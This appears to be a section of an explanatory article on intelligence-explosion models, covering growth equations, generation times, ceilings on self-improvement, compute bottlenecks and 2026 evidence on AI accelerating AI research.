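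More researchers may also produce more papers without much more progress. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, yet one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of a decade. They point to a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more. AI Futures Project accepts that conformity could slow AI research, as it could slow anything else. Copies of a single AI system might be especially prone to conformity because they would tend to favour the same ideas.

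### Growth that reaches infinity

Ord starts from an equation that many models of self-improvement use:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the system's ability, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r describes how strongly present ability affects further progress. If r is 0, ability has no effect on progress, and A rises in a straight line. If r is 1, A grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals. If r is more than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity at a definite moment, which mathematicians call a singularity.

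For example, if r is 2 and both k and the starting ability are 1, then A = 1 ÷ (1 − t). Ability doubles by time 0.5, reaches ten times its starting level by 0.9 and a thousand times by 0.999, and becomes infinite at 1. Bostrom's book contains a model of this kind. According to Thorstad, intelligence in that model doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

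A standard economic model of research suggests what r might be. Twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The model therefore raises the number of researchers to a power λ of at most 1. It uses another number, β, for how quickly ideas become harder to find. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of computers, and that A measures how efficiently they use those computers. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, and the equations combine to give

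r = 1 + λ − β

Growth therefore reaches infinity if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty. The history of computer chips would fit a β about one-fifth as large as λ, but only if no input other than research labour mattered.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become literally infinite. A singularity in the equation suggests that the equation will stop describing the real system before that point. Thorstad gives the example of researchers who in 1960 fitted an equation of this type to world population growth and found that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

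Growth can also be faster than exponential and never reach infinity. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third of a year, and so on. The doublings keep speeding up, but 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no limit, so no date arrives by which infinitely many have happened. Ord gives dA/dt = A log(A) as an equation that behaves much like this. To test any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), one adds up the time needed for each small gain:

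time to reach infinity = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from the starting ability to infinity

If the total is finite and f(A) is always positive, there is a singularity. If the total is infinite, A still grows without limit but is finite at every date.

### Why the loop would have to get shorter

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI systems in steps. They have to design, train and test each model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*, and shows that it affects the outcome more than the size of the gain from each cycle does.

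If every round of self-improvement takes at least a month, at most twelve fit in a year, and twelve finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each one is. A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the time per round has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the rounds' combined length is finite.

The gains must also add up to an unlimited total, and infinitely many gains don't always do so. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives the example of a system whose improvements are each half as large as the one before. If the system starts at 1 and gains ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on, it can improve forever without reaching 2.

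In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, who devised the method of weighting hypotheses that AIXI uses, gave an early example of a shrinking generation time. If computers did the work of making computers faster, each doubling of their speed would halve the time needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and their speed would reach infinity after four years.

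The table below uses a similar example, in which each turn of the loop doubles the system's ability. The first turn takes 12 months, and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, unless that would be shorter than a set minimum. The figures show ability as a multiple of the starting level.

| Month | Every turn takes 12 months | Minimum of 6 months | Minimum of 1.5 months | No minimum |
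|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 21 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 24 | 4 | 8 | 32 | infinite |
| 36 | 8 | 32 | 8,192 | – |

If each doubling of ability takes at least 1.5 months, there is no singularity, but ability still increases 256-fold between months 24 and 36. If each doubling takes at least six months, ability only quadruples in the same period. The minimum doubling time therefore matters much more in practice than whether growth could ever become infinite. The example also favors fast growth, because it assumes that doubling the system's ability never becomes harder.

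Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could get arbitrarily close to zero. A system can already rewrite the instructions and tools around a model within seconds, but these are only a small part of what makes AI better, so the gains would soon run out. Designing a better way to train a large model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print advanced chips could take decades. AI might greatly speed up all of these steps, but each probably has a minimum duration.

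He therefore considers it plausible that progress will start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then become faster than exponential as AI systems take over the research and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate than at the start, and then level off as the remaining improvements run out.

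AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that none of this has to happen suddenly, but compares the process to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but much too steep to ski down. Ord adds that progress could be dangerously fast without accelerating. If AI systems simply made research ten times as fast, people would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### Where it might stop

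Fast growth can still end at a modest level. Ord lists several possible ceilings:

- Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments. It could also lose a game from a bad enough position, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
- A given amount of matter and energy may support only so much intelligence. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and it would take a very long time to reach many of the others.
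- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer that physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm for the same computer.
- The available training data may lack what a system needs to learn some skills, especially knowledge that people can't put into words.
- The process may stop before any of these limits because of weaknesses in the system that started it.

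Ord warns that people sometimes tacitly assume that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting machine as omniscient or perfectly rational. The explosion might stop well short of those limits. Two explosions might also end at different levels if they started from different systems or used different hardware.

Perhaps the most important point for stories about near-unlimited power is that an intelligence explosion would give people a reason to expect a more capable machine, but not an optimal agent like AIXI. The ceilings on self-improvement don't have to be near the human level, though. Chess programs, for example, are imperfect but far better than any human.

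### Is computing power a bottleneck?

Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so the fastest scenarios usually assume that AI systems improve their own software and run on the computers that already exist. The main objection is that AI research is experimental. Researchers often can't tell whether a new method works until they have trained a model with it, and a million brilliant researchers would still have to share the same computers.

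Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which the research organisation describes as a rough note, sets out the objection with a formula from economics:

pace of progress = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and L is research labour, both set to 1 at today's levels. ρ describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative and computing power stays fixed, progress can never be more than 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast as it is now, however many researchers there are.

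| Value of ρ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no limit |

Epoch AI set ρ to −0.4, based on a study of labour and equipment in American manufacturing. Estimates for the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Extra labour may add little even when progress is well below the limit. A thousand times as much research labour makes progress only about ten times as fast if ρ is −0.2, compared with about 32 times as fast if ρ is 0.

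Forethought gives several reasons to think that computing power would be less of a bottleneck in AI research than these estimates suggest. Economists typically measure ρ where the ratio of labour to equipment varies by a factor of about two, so the figures may be useless when labour increases a thousandfold. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Researchers can also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and learn from smaller models. As algorithms become more efficient, a company can run more experiments on the same computers.

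Sceptics reply that small experiments aren't enough, because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. They think progress is limited by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Forethought answers that over the past ten years, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer such experiments have been possible, yet progress hasn't slowed. The number of researchers also rose quickly during that time, which may have made up for the loss. But if it did, large experiments are not an absolute bottleneck.

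The available data don't settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and computing power from 2014 to 2024. If companies buy much more computing power per researcher when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, this suggests that one can replace the other. The study used this relationship to estimate a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, computing power eventually holds progress back, while a value above 1 means labour can replace computing power well enough to avoid a strict limit.

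When Whitfill and Wu counted all research computing alike, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make an explosion in software at least possible. When they allowed for the growing size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers are of almost no use without more large experiments. Both estimates come from only 27 observations and assume that every company's research computing was always one-third of its training computing, because no better figures were available. If that proportion changed much over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

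Computing power may also limit how much a better algorithm can do. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once they needed more computing power than was available, and progress would stall until somebody built more computers. But past improvements may have favored large models only because developers expected more computing power each year and looked for methods that would use it. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work with what they have.

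Companies can use the income from better AI to buy more chips, so computing power need not stay fixed. This loop is slower than improving software, and it depends on people's consent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that, despite these bottlenecks, there will be a software explosion, in which better software alone has the same effect within a year as multiplying the computing power used in training by at least 100,000. At recent rates of progress in software and hardware combined, that gain would take about four and a half years. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use a different threshold. They estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three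 years of AI progress into less than one, but only a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures are informed judgements that depend heavily on the models behind them, but even people who take the idea seriously seem to consider the most extreme versions unlikely.

People could also be a bottleneck. If they still had to do a tenth of the research work, and AI did the rest instantly, research would become at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which lets a company get more AI labour from the same computers, from greater capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. More copies of a system that lacks good research judgement would not remove the need for people who have it. The paper's model leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments.

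### Evidence from 2026

Most measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research come from the companies that build it, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reported that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its comparison of research decisions made by people and AI, Mythos Preview did better than the human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

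These figures point in the same direction, but none measures how much faster AI improves. An engineer can write eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, and a hundredfold increase may start from almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. In a wider METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI had increased their productivity by a factor of 1.4 to 2. An influential 2025 trial found that AI made experienced programmers less productive, although the trial used older models.

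Cunningham and colleagues use the available data to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating by itself, without more people or computers. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases by 1%, which they estimate at about 1%;
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes one point more capable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests;
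- how much the index rises when algorithms become more efficient, which they estimate at about 6.5 points for each roughly 2.7-fold improvement.

The loop sustains itself if the product is more than 1. With these estimates, that would require each extra point on the index to increase research productivity by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

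To see whether AI has reached that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI made no difference to productivity at the start of that period and quadrupled it by the end, the average gain was about 9% per point. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold. They conclude that the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over this period but appears to be getting stronger.

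The recent rate could be higher than the average. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the rate would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was twofold over the same eight points, it would be about 9%. The answer therefore depends on when the gain occurred and how large it was, which the companies know only from their employees' impressions. The calculation also treats engineers' productivity as the whole of research effort, although experiments and computing power matter too.

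A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. With the fourfold estimate, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. In this model, each improvement leads to another about 0.56 times its size, so the total eventually reaches about 2.3 times the original improvement. AI could therefore more than double the effect of any increase in people or computers without setting off an explosion.

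Acceleration might also be brief. Suppose two parts of the training process each account for half of its cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that part free, training would still cost half as much as before, and further progress would depend on the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so AI systems might improve quickly at AI research but much more slowly at open-ended tasks.

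Forecasts differ widely. In a METR survey in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines hardware and software improvements, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Such a system would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, since its successors might improve only slowly.

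Ord doubts that measurements from a short period could show whether an intelligence explosion was coming. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many models would predict a singularity, but the same pattern could continue forever without one. Stronger feedback would still be some evidence of an explosion, but the feedback could weaken later as the easy improvements ran out. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times. A company knows how long its training runs take, so this should be easier to check than its engineers' estimates of their own productivity.
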